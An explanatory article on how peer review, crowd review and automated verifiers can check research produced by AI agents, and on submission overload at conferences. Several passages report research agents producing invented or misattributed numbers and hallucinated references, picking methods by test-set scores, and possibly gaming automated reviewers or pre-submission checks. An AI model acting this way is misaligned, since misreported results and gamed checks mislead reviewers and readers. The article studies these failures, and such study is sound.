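# Peer Review and Crowd Oversight of Machine-Generated Research Findings

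## What it means to check a finding made by an AI system

In peer review, specialists judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. Their review is meant to be a second check, after an author has already checked the work and agreed to answer for it. Since 2024, language models connected to software tools have also written complete papers, and these may not have had that first check. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe setting groups of coding agents to work in several areas of optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced drafts and proofs that the two researchers expect would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, so the work looks worth reading, but nobody, including its nominal authors, has read all of it.

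A *research agent* is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project and chooses what to do next. A *machine-generated finding* is a research claim whose central idea, experiment or proof came mainly from an AI system.

The AI Scientist, which researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic partners, is one such agent. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and a language model proposes research directions, each with a rationale and a plan for experiments. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas too close to existing work, then writes code and runs the experiments. The version that starts without a human-written template gets a rough implementation working, tunes the settings, carries out the planned experiments, and then removes parts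 of the method to see which matter. Each stage starts from the best-performing variant of the previous one. The system keeps notes like a laboratory journal, fills in a conference template section by section, and produces five reviews of its own paper and a verdict based on them. The team sent three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the usual bar for acceptance. For these papers, people picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them.

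### What a reader has to establish

Someone who wants to rely on an AI system's finding needs to know whether it is correct, new, reproducible and important, and whether it fairly represents everything the system tried.

An AI-written manuscript may be less reliable than its finished look suggests. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarizes an independent test of the AI Scientist by Beel and colleagues in 2025, in which five of twelve experiments failed to run and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit of 75 AI-written papers in which every competing system produced some failures of evidence, including fictional method sections. In the worst case, 21% of references were hallucinated. The auditors were promoting their own system, so their comparison with it deserves some caution.

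Invented numbers may be a smaller problem than real numbers attached to the wrong claims. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an integrity check by a language model. The pass rate depends on which model does the checking, since a second model passed twice as many in a sample of 30 submissions. The team labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. Of those without proper support, about four in five appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, an accuracy figure might be real but come from another model. The obvious automated test, which looks for the number anywhere in the agent's output, accepted 87 to 95% of these misplaced figures.

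Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether the words around a number identify the result it came from. Human annotators agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and the annotators could trace most of the rest, so the lack of certification is weak evidence that a number is wrong. A traceable number can also come from a badly designed experiment.

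A finding is novel only if it appears nowhere else in print, and an agent cannot check all of that literature because some of it is behind paywalls. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, that scoring ideas one at a time cannot detect repetition across them, since a thousand proposals may each look new against the literature and still be variations on a handful of templates.

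To reproduce a computational result, a second team needs the code and data, and usually also the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a run) and a trace (a record of the prompts, tool calls and outputs). Rerunning the work cannot show whether the result is important, and Yamada and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas first among the AI Scientist's common failures.

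The last of the five, selection, is the hardest to see from outside. Machine-learning researchers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing among methods, and a test set that they should use only once, at the end. An agent that tries many methods and keeps whichever does best on the test set will report a score that partly reflects luck. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems for this, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on every measure and reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate now had the worst test score. A system that chose by validation score would have made the same choice as before, but both systems favoured candidates with high test scores.

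A careful referee might not have caught the flaw from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues gave a language model the finished papers and asked it to say which contained a methodological flaw of this general sort. It was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives later figures for the audit of 53.7% and 81.5%. A human expert might do better than a language model, but the expert would also lack any information the paper leaves out.

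The same point applies to the manual filtering at Sakana. Yamada and colleagues argue that without it the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at greater total cost. That is true of the papers, but a reader also needs to know how many outputs Sakana discarded to judge how often the system gets things right.

### Reviewers, crowds and verifiers

In *blind review*, the reviewers do not know who, or what, wrote the paper. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American national standard, replaces "blind" with "anonymized" and distinguishes three degrees. In single-anonymized review, the author does not know who the reviewer is. In double-anonymized review, the reviewer also does not know who the author is, and in triple-anonymized review, the editor does not know who either of them is. At the workshop that considered the AI Scientist's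 papers, reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

*Post-publication review* is criticism of a finding after it has become public. It may be open to any reader or only to people an editor invites. The term here includes comments on independent sites such as PubPeer, where readers discuss published papers. NISO has a narrower category that covers comments on the publisher's own platform but excludes those sites. *Crowd review* is checking by many self-selected people whose comments or ratings are public or are combined by a rule. An open comment thread under a published paper is both post-publication review and crowd review.

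An *automated reviewer* is an AI system that criticises or scores a paper. A *verifier* is a check whose verdict does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper, such as a program that checks a proof or a rerun of the code. Both can run without a person, so they are easy to confuse, but Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, insist on the distinction. An automated reviewer can flag a claim that looks unsupported or contradicts another section. It cannot determine from the text whether the experiment ran correctly or the statistics are valid, which has to be checked against the data, the code or the world. An agent that revises its draft in response to such criticism may improve the prose and leave a wrong claim unchanged. A human referee who sees only the manuscript has much the same limitation.

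### How strong each check is

Ding and colleagues rank checks by soundness (whether a pass means that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether an agent can pass without being right). Of the eight levels in their ranking, these five matter most here, strongest first.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows by the rules of logic | Whether the formal statement matches the claim in words |
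| Executable test | The program or formula works on the cases in the test | Other cases, and whether it works for the supposed reason |
| Physical experiment or simulation | The material, or its simulated stand-in, behaved as predicted | Whether the researchers read the measurement correctly, or the simulator is faithful |
| Expert judgement | A competent person found no fatal flaw in what they saw | Whatever they did not see, and their own mistakes |
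| A model's opinion | The paper looks good to the model | Almost everything else |

The missing levels of checking are checks that a cited source supports a claim, models trained as verifiers, and agreement among several agents. These are mostly partial substitutes for the other levels.

The most rigorous check is *formalization*, in which a person or an AI system rewrites a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A false step is very unlikely to pass, however confidently the proof is worded. But a valid formal statement can still describe a slightly different theorem from the one announced, and the proof checker cannot detect the difference. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that after the announcement, comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim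 was still part of the unfinished independent review.

One rung down, an agent may find an equation that predicts data it has never seen. This test shows that the equation fits the data, but not whether it is a law of nature or one of many formulas that happen to suit the sample. Physical experiments leave a similar gap. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds, and critics later questioned how it had identified what it made. The order of these two rungs, tests and physical experiments, is the most debatable part of the ladder. Ding and colleagues put tests higher because they are more nearly automatic and harder to game. But a test that the agent wrote is surely a weaker check than a reading from somebody else's instrument.

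Expert judgement depends on what the expert can see. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which people guided a coding agent by commenting only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because the output did not reveal bugs in the internal logic. Once the code was visible, the agent started to make progress again. The developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow reported that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers and their own writing. Using several of them helps less than one might hope, because models with similar training are prone to *correlated errors*, or shared mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

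The ranking applies to single claims, and most papers make several. A manuscript may contain a machine-checked lemma, a benchmark score from a rerun, and a closing paragraph on the implications for the field. Only the lemma gets the top grade, even if it makes readers more confident in the rest.

### What developers make available

Most of these checks need material beyond the paper, and Ding and colleagues measured how often developers supply it. They searched for work up to June 2026, screened 125 candidates, and kept 35. One coder read 26 of these in full, 24 of them runnable systems, and recorded seven features of each, including what the developers had released, how the system checked novelty, and how the developers chose which results to report.

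Of the 24 systems, 20 (83%) came with code and 17 (71%) with prompts. Only nine (38%) came with seeds or execution traces, the records that would let an outsider retrace a particular run, and the full coding lists just two with both. Nine (38%) reported any method of checking novelty, and in each case the entry is an automated literature search. For 16 systems (67%), developers disclosed how they selected results, though the selection method may still be a poor one.

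A second coder independently labelled ten of the systems and agreed with the first 90% of the time on released material, 60% on novelty checks and on selection, and 50% on the degree of autonomy. The second coder read only the abstracts, which rarely mention seeds or selection rules, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information. Nobody has independently repeated the full-text reading behind the headline figures. Ding and colleagues treat the novelty and selection rates as showing only a direction. They did not try to run the code, so 83% is the share of systems with a public repository, and the share with a working one could be well below that.

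### The loop from one finding to the next

A check does more than settle the fate of one paper, because its result can change what comes afterwards. The path has five steps.

1. **Intake.** A finding arrives, and someone decides whether it gets a full review. A cheap first screening of this kind is called *triage*.
2. **Review.** Experts, automated reviewers, verifiers or members of the public examine it.
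3. **Combination of judgements.** An editor, a vote, an average or another model turns several opinions into one verdict.
4. **Return of feedback.** The verdict and the comments go back to the people or the agent responsible.
5. **Next work.** Those people, or the agent, revise the paper or choose a new project in the light of what came back.

With human authors, the cycle of review and new work takes months, but a research agent can run it inside one program. In the original version of the system described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), the prompt for each new idea draws on an archive of earlier ideas, which can include their numerical scores from the automated reviewer. Those scores can therefore influence what the system studies next as well as how it writes.

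Using review scores as feedback could improve a system's later work if the scores track quality, but it could also just make that work look better. Ding and colleagues argue that a system that learns from a reviewer will be trained towards whatever the reviewer rewards, such as confident phrasing or a familiar section structure, so its output can come to match the reviewer's preferences without any improvement in the science. The extent of this risk depends on the source of the feedback. Nine of the 24 systems in the survey used results to set their next step. Seven of them relied on an internal metric, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer, and the developers of an eighth claimed a feedback loop without showing how it worked. The ninth, a 2020 materials-discovery system called CAMEO that predates language-model agents, chose each new experiment based on a physical measurement.

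## When more papers arrive than reviewers can read

Peer review runs into trouble at submission because writing a paper has become much easier than checking one. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) describes giving a coding agent a few earlier papers and a generic outline of the research process. The agent produced a plausible submission in a few hours on a machine with graphics processors. Some people generate papers this way in bulk. *Fighting Fire with Fire* cites the public dashboard of Project APE, an automated pipeline for economics, which lists more than 400 papers produced within two months.

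Reading a paper takes as long as it used to. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) assumes that a proper review takes two hours. That is enough time to read a paper closely but rarely enough to rerun its experiments. Large machine-learning conferences get three reviews of each paper, so every submission uses six hours of expert time. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 30,709 submissions in 2026. At that rate, its reviewers spent about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work, three-quarters of it on papers that the conference rejected.

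### A worked example of the queue

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a week and its reviewers can handle 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 2,080 after a year. If reviewers take papers in order, a paper submitted at that point will wait about 35 weeks before anyone opens it.

The editors now introduce triage and turn away half of the papers after a quick look. The reviewers can handle the remaining fifty a week, so the backlog stops growing. If the editors also triage the old papers, the ten spare reviews a week will clear what is left in two years.

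Screening rejects some good papers. If 20 of the 100 papers each week are good, tossing a coin would reject about ten of them. A screen that wrongly rejects only one good paper in ten would still reject two a week, or about 100 a year. The editors would not notice, because nobody reads the rejected papers in full. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest sending a random 5% of the rejected papers on to the next stage anyway, to estimate how many the screen gets wrong.

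The stability is also easily lost. If a quick look takes a tenth of the effort of a review and the same people do both, triage takes up the equivalent of ten reviews a week, which is all the spare capacity. Growth in submissions would have the same effect. NeurIPS submissions rose by 42% between 2025 and 2026. If the journal's intake grew at that pace, half of it would exceed 60 papers a week after about six months.

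A conference has a fixed date, so it cannot let papers pile up in this way. It has to find more reviewers or settle for worse reviews, and overload harms the quality of its decisions more than it lengthens waiting times.

### How fast submissions have grown

NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Let Papers Flow* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Over the same period, submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, rose from 2,594 to 11,603. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) notes that ICML 2026 received more than twice as many submissions as the year before, and Arbuzov and colleagues cite an expectation that ICLR 2027 will receive more than 60,000.

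AI systems cannot be responsible for all of the increase in submissions. NeurIPS submissions nearly quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, before any language model could write a passable paper. The field itself was growing, and a count of submissions cannot separate that growth from the effect of AI.

So far the conferences have mostly kept up by recruiting more reviewers. NeurIPS had 10,406 reviewers in 2022 and 20,518 in 2025, so the minimum load stayed at about three reviews each. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to AAAI, a general AI conference, roughly doubled for 2026 to nearly 29,000, while the committee tripled to 28,000 people. He and colleagues report that the NeurIPS 2025 chairs linked recruitment on this scale to less experienced reviewers and noisier decisions. Liu (2026), following earlier work by Bergstrom and Gross, describes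 how this could become a cycle. Overworked or underqualified reviewers make more mistakes, which gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so authors submit more of them.

### What one journal measured

The best evidence on AI's share of the growth comes from the management journal *Organization Science*, whose editors could see rejected papers as well as published ones. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran the abstracts and reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores each text from zero (human) to one (AI-generated).

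Submissions were 42% higher between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. About half of the earlier period, which the editors call "before ChatGPT", falls after the chatbot's release in November 2022, so if anything the comparison understates the change. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, while the increase in those with more AI writing offset that decline and accounted for all of the growth.

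Editors at the journal can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is a form of triage. They rejected AI-heavy papers far more often:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

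Part of the gap reflects who uses AI. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had higher rejection rates whether or not they used it. After adjusting for team location, readability and the handling editor, papers with fully AI-written abstracts were still about 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected immediately than papers with fully human-written ones. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision. Heavy AI use may therefore mostly identify authors whose papers the editors would have rejected anyway, so the table is poor evidence that using AI makes a given paper worse.

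Incentives seem to matter too. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 business schools that had published more in prestigious journals after a ranking based on such papers appeared in 2005, and matched them with 48 that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions with AI writing rose more at the schools that had responded more to the ranking. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of incentives is noisy, but the result fits the idea that people use an easy way of writing papers most where their employers count papers.

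A detector's score should be interpreted carefully. In an independent test, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. Other detectors have done much worse. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, mentions a study in which detectors misclassified over half of the samples by non-native English writers. Even with Pangram, the editors draw conclusions only about aggregate trends, not single papers. In 230 full manuscripts, they found that an AI-heavy abstract usually meant an AI-heavy paper, but some papers with human-looking abstracts had AI-written bodies.

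The larger limit is that a detector analyzes only prose, so it can't be used to determine whether an AI system had the idea, wrote the code or ran the analysis. A scientist may use a chatbot to write up her own careful work, and someone else may rewrite a machine-generated finding by hand. The *Organization Science* figures therefore measure machine-written text, which only partly overlaps with machine-generated research.

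Almost all the papers the journal published had low AI scores, so its screening still works. It works because the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, unpaid. Reviewers have also started using AI to save effort, and over 30% of recent reviews contain some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's habits, and found that the AI-written ones focused more on theory and less on data. These reviews had no detectable effect on decisions, perhaps because editors ignored them. If so, each paper gets fewer useful reviews than the number submitted.

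### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Some errors get past reviewers even when a quick search would expose them. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the detection company GPTZero checked the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. GPTZero found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, about 1%, even though at least three reviewers had assessed each paper. One paper listed "John Doe and Jane Smith" as the authors of a source, and another had 15 invented references.

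GPTZero sells detection tools and used the analysis to promote its citation checker, so it had a reason to look for a striking number. But anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so this claim is easier to verify than a judgment about writing style.

Biomedicine has the same problem. Rock-Torcivia describes an analysis of 2.5 million papers that found invented references in about 2,800 of them. The rate in 2025 was more than 12 times the rate in 2023. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the affected papers, and never because of the invented references. The affected papers included 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments.

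An invented reference suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up the source, though it does not make the result false. Looking up a source is one of the easiest checks, so reviewers may well be skipping harder ones, such as comparing a table with the code that produced it.

### The curl bug bounty

Software maintainers faced this problem before most journals did. Many projects offer a *bug bounty*, a payment to anyone who reports a security flaw. The volunteers behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, started one in April 2019 and ended it in January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

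Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, had tried milder measures first, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He added a form that asked people whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped a little. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes a post in which he complains about the mental toll of the reports and how long some took to debunk. A maintainer has to work out why a false report is wrong, and the sender can keep arguing for it with almost no effort.

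According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. A perfectly enforced ban on AI assistance would have kept those out too.

The maintainers could at least stop paying, but a journal cannot remove the incentive to submit, because publication is itself the reward. Universities could remove it by no longer counting papers, and the pattern among business schools at *Organization Science* suggests that this might reduce submissions.

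### What journals, conferences and archives have tried

Most journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI and rely on them to be honest. Editors learn something about the honest authors this way, but they still receive just as many papers, and the curl form shows how quickly people can stop being honest when honesty is penalized.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, now bans authors for a year if they submit AI output that they have plainly not checked. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the rule in May 2026. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", and CERN Courier (2026) gives as examples an invented reference or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only once a reputable venue has accepted them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review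 Middle East. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), in Times Higher Education, reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The high threshold protects honest authors, but it also means that people can submit bad research and avoid the ban by deleting the stray notes and running a citation checker.

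arXiv also requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author. This puts somebody's reputation behind a newcomer at little cost to moderators. But it is hard on people without contacts, and an endorser need not have checked the work.

ICLR has limited how many papers each person can submit. For 2027, nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, a cap that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. Authors may also submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. To explain the one-paper limit, ICLR says that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers. It rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, although some were excellent. The organisers admit that this limit will hurt some established researchers from other fields and that it tempts qualified reviewers to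 put their names on papers they did not work on.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the limit on new authors and found little benefit. The limit blocked 3.6% of submissions and saved about 4% of reviewing hours, and recent entrants to the field led 76% of the blocked papers. In their model, however, past acceptance is mostly luck, so the blocked papers are about as good as the others. ICLR's records suggest that such papers are worse on average. The model also contains no low-effort papers, which ICLR most wants to stop. The simulation therefore probably underestimates the limit's effect on quality, though the small saving in hours is harder to dispute.

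A submission fee would charge authors for the reviewing time they use. At six expert hours per paper and, say, $50 an hour, the fee would be $300. A company running a research agent could easily pay that per paper, while a student without a grant might not submit at all. Many conferences instead ask each submission's authors to supply a reviewer from among themselves. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of papers, provided that the authors are qualified to review, and ICLR's 20% figure shows how often they are not.

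A venue can also put less reviewing effort into each paper. Reiter (2026), in *what is the purpose of acl conferences*, proposes that the main computational linguistics conferences use two reviewers instead of three, and use language models to find invented references. In the queue example, using two reviewers per paper would raise capacity from 60 to 90 papers a week, but the backlog would still grow by ten a week. Reiter expects the conferences to lose prestige and would welcome it, because people who mainly want prestigious publications might then go elsewhere.

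Arbuzov and colleagues' more ambitious proposal is to review papers in stages. An AI system first screens out the least ready fifth of papers. Other authors at the conference then rank short summaries of the rest, ten at a time, and twenty people rank each summary. Only the top 30% of submissions get three full reviews. In their simulation, this process takes 3.4 expert hours per paper instead of six. It accepts 95.5% of the papers that belong in the top 3–10%, compared with 74% under the present system.

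Those figures depend on how much a person can learn from a summary in six minutes. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a six-minute judgement is as reliable as a full review is today, but nobody has measured this. With three times as much noise in the rankings, the acceptance rate for those papers falls to 85.8%, still above today's. A bad AI screen would do more damage among the very best papers. If the screen were eight times as noisy as a human review, the conference would accept 93.4% of the best 0.5% of papers, down from 98% now.

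This model defines quality as whatever reviewers tend to agree on, so if they all like polished writing, it counts polish as quality. Arbuzov and colleagues tested this by adding an appeal unrelated to merit. The present system then became more consistent but accepted fewer deserving papers. Research agents produce polished writing easily, so this may be the result that matters most for machine-generated findings.

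### The case for accepting the growth

He and colleagues think that limiting submissions is a mistake. In their view, the scarce resource is trusted human attention, and conferences waste it by giving every paper roughly the same amount. When research takes less effort, labs could produce more replications, negative results and small corrections, which often go unpublished because labs save their effort for their most promising work. Caps on submissions would discourage these papers. Equal attention is also easy to exploit, since a well-funded lab can submit many versions of one idea and get a full set of reviews for each.

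One proposal would have software make the first pass over every submission. It would check the formatting and disclosures, list the paper's claims, look for missing comparisons, try to run the code and group near-duplicates. Its report would recommend whether a human expert should look more closely, and people would make the final decision on doubtful cases and appeals. In a hypothetical example, the code runs but the paper omits an important rival method, so the software passes it to an expert. Conferences would certify sound work year-round and separately choose a few papers for talks and prizes.

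He and colleagues give a condition for when this would save money. Let *h* be the hours that a paper takes under ordinary review, *H* the hours for a paper that the software passes to experts, and *p* the share of papers it passes on. Let *w* be the value of an expert hour, *c* the computing cost per paper, and *E* the average cost per paper of the software's mistakes. Ordinary review costs *hw* per paper and the new system costs *c* + *pHw* + *E*, so the new system is cheaper when

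*p* < *h*/*H* − (*c* + *E*)/(*Hw*).

If ordinary review takes six hours and a difficult case takes eight, the software saves expert time as long as it refers fewer than 75% of papers to experts, ignoring computing costs and mistakes. A backlog can still grow despite that saving. The journal in the queue example has 360 expert hours a week, enough for 45 difficult cases. If 100 papers arrived each week and the software referred 60 of them, the journal would spend less expert time per paper on average but still fall behind by 15 papers a week.

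He and colleagues also argue that as expert time becomes more valuable, the last term shrinks towards zero and only *h*/*H* matters. That is true only if the cost of mistakes stays fixed. When the software clears a bad paper, other experts may waste time building on it, and that time becomes more valuable too. If the software wrongly cleared 5% of papers and each one wasted 40 expert hours, the limit would fall from 75% to 50%, however valuable expert time became.

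AAAI has shown that AI can review papers at the volume a large conference receives. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones, and Verma reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews in under a day. This speed doesn't show that AI reviews are accurate, and in Verma's own test four of six models accepted nearly every paper.

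In a survey cited by *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers also did not support official AI-generated reviews. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that an automated check stops being a neutral diagnostic once a venue builds it into review. A check for runnable code, for instance, would favour papers that come with code over theoretical ones, and a conference should decide openly whether it wants that.

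The hardest objection to answer is that authors will tailor their papers to the software. He and colleagues want conferences to offer everyone some of the same checks before submission, so that rich labs have no private advantage. A research agent could then revise a paper repeatedly until it passed those checks. He and colleagues foresee such gaming and suggest changing the checks regularly, combining independent ones and punishing deliberate manipulation. They have not tried any of this at a conference, and they call for live trials.

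## Review by human experts

A referee for a machine-learning conference usually spends a few hours on a paper. She compares its claims with the work she already knows, judges whether the experiments support the conclusions, then writes a critique and gives a score. At NeurIPS, the authors then get a week to reply. After that, the referees discuss the paper, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision.

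Human reviewers take much of a paper on trust. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes that reviewers who are short of time often skip inspecting the code and cross-checking the literature. They also rarely have time to rerun the experiments or go through the raw data. Proofs get uneven attention. The 2021 NeurIPS form asked referees to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the three lowest ratings all included the words "Math/other details were not carefully checked". Only referees who chose 5 claimed to have checked them carefully.

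Referees also notice different things, so one could easily miss a fault that another would catch. In the same study, in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points the first had raised.

### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014, the conference's chairs picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), the chairs' retrospective, reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

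The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers. This time the reviewers did not know that a second copy of each paper existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
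| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The overall disagreement rate makes the process look more reliable than it is, because most submissions are rejected and two committees can easily agree on those. The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%. The fourth row matters more to someone reading a published paper, because it shows that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

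Many of these disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their supervisors about the papers that had split the committees, and 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee accepted were eventually rejected because of a flaw the chairs considered fatal.

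The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One recommended 29 for a talk or other special mention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e* is that reviewer's own opinion of this paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, then, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

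Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel some of this noise. In a simulation based on these numbers, a second committee accepted just over 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. The real second committees accepted about half. The difference was within the margin of error in 2014, but the larger 2021 experiment also found about half, so the simulation is probably a little optimistic. The problem is unlikely to be limited to NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise from ICLR's review records for 2017 to 2025, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper closely matches the disagreement that NeurIPS measured in 2021.

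More agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. As an outside measure of quality, they used the citations that papers had collected seven years later. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. Citations are a crude measure and don't show whether a paper is correct, but the same asymmetry appears in reviews of machine-written papers.

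### Machine-written papers under review

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomes negative results. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team had selected papers that fitted the topic, had working code that matched the idea, and were correctly formatted. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted. The team withdrew the successful paper after review, as agreed in advance. The organisers therefore never carried out their own final review, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected the paper at that point.

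One acceptance from three submissions is not remarkable at a workshop like this. If each paper had a 70% chance, the team could expect about two acceptances and would have a 97% chance of at least one. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, made much the same point in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, comparing the result to that of a mediocre graduate student. But three papers are too few to show that the system was worse than the average author.

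The successful paper tested whether adding a penalty during training would help a neural network called an LSTM solve arithmetic problems it had not seen before, and reported that it did not. When the team examined the code, it found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The test therefore partly measured memorization, so it was a poor basis for any conclusion about unseen problems, including a negative one. The two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reprint do not mention the overlap.

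The paper also credited the LSTM to the wrong researchers, and it described the penalty so unclearly that a reader might think it applied to the network's internal state, when the code applied it to the representation of the input. One reviewer seems to have made this mistake. His summary describes a penalty on the internal state, and he gave the paper its 7, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. Another reviewer, who gave a 6, reported a confidence of only 2, the level for someone who quite likely missed central parts of the paper.

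Yamada and colleagues judged one of the three papers good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. Their earlier technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), includes an internal review that gives a generated paper 3 out of 10 as a workshop submission, citing duplicated and wrongly described figures.

A research agent called Zochi, from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at a more selective venue, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main conference, or about one in five. But people did more of the work in this case. According to the website CSPaper, Intology's staff verified the experimental results before submission and wrote the reply to the reviewers. Verifying results may catch errors that reviewers would have found, and a good reply may persuade a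 doubtful reviewer. The acceptance therefore can't show how Zochi would have done alone.

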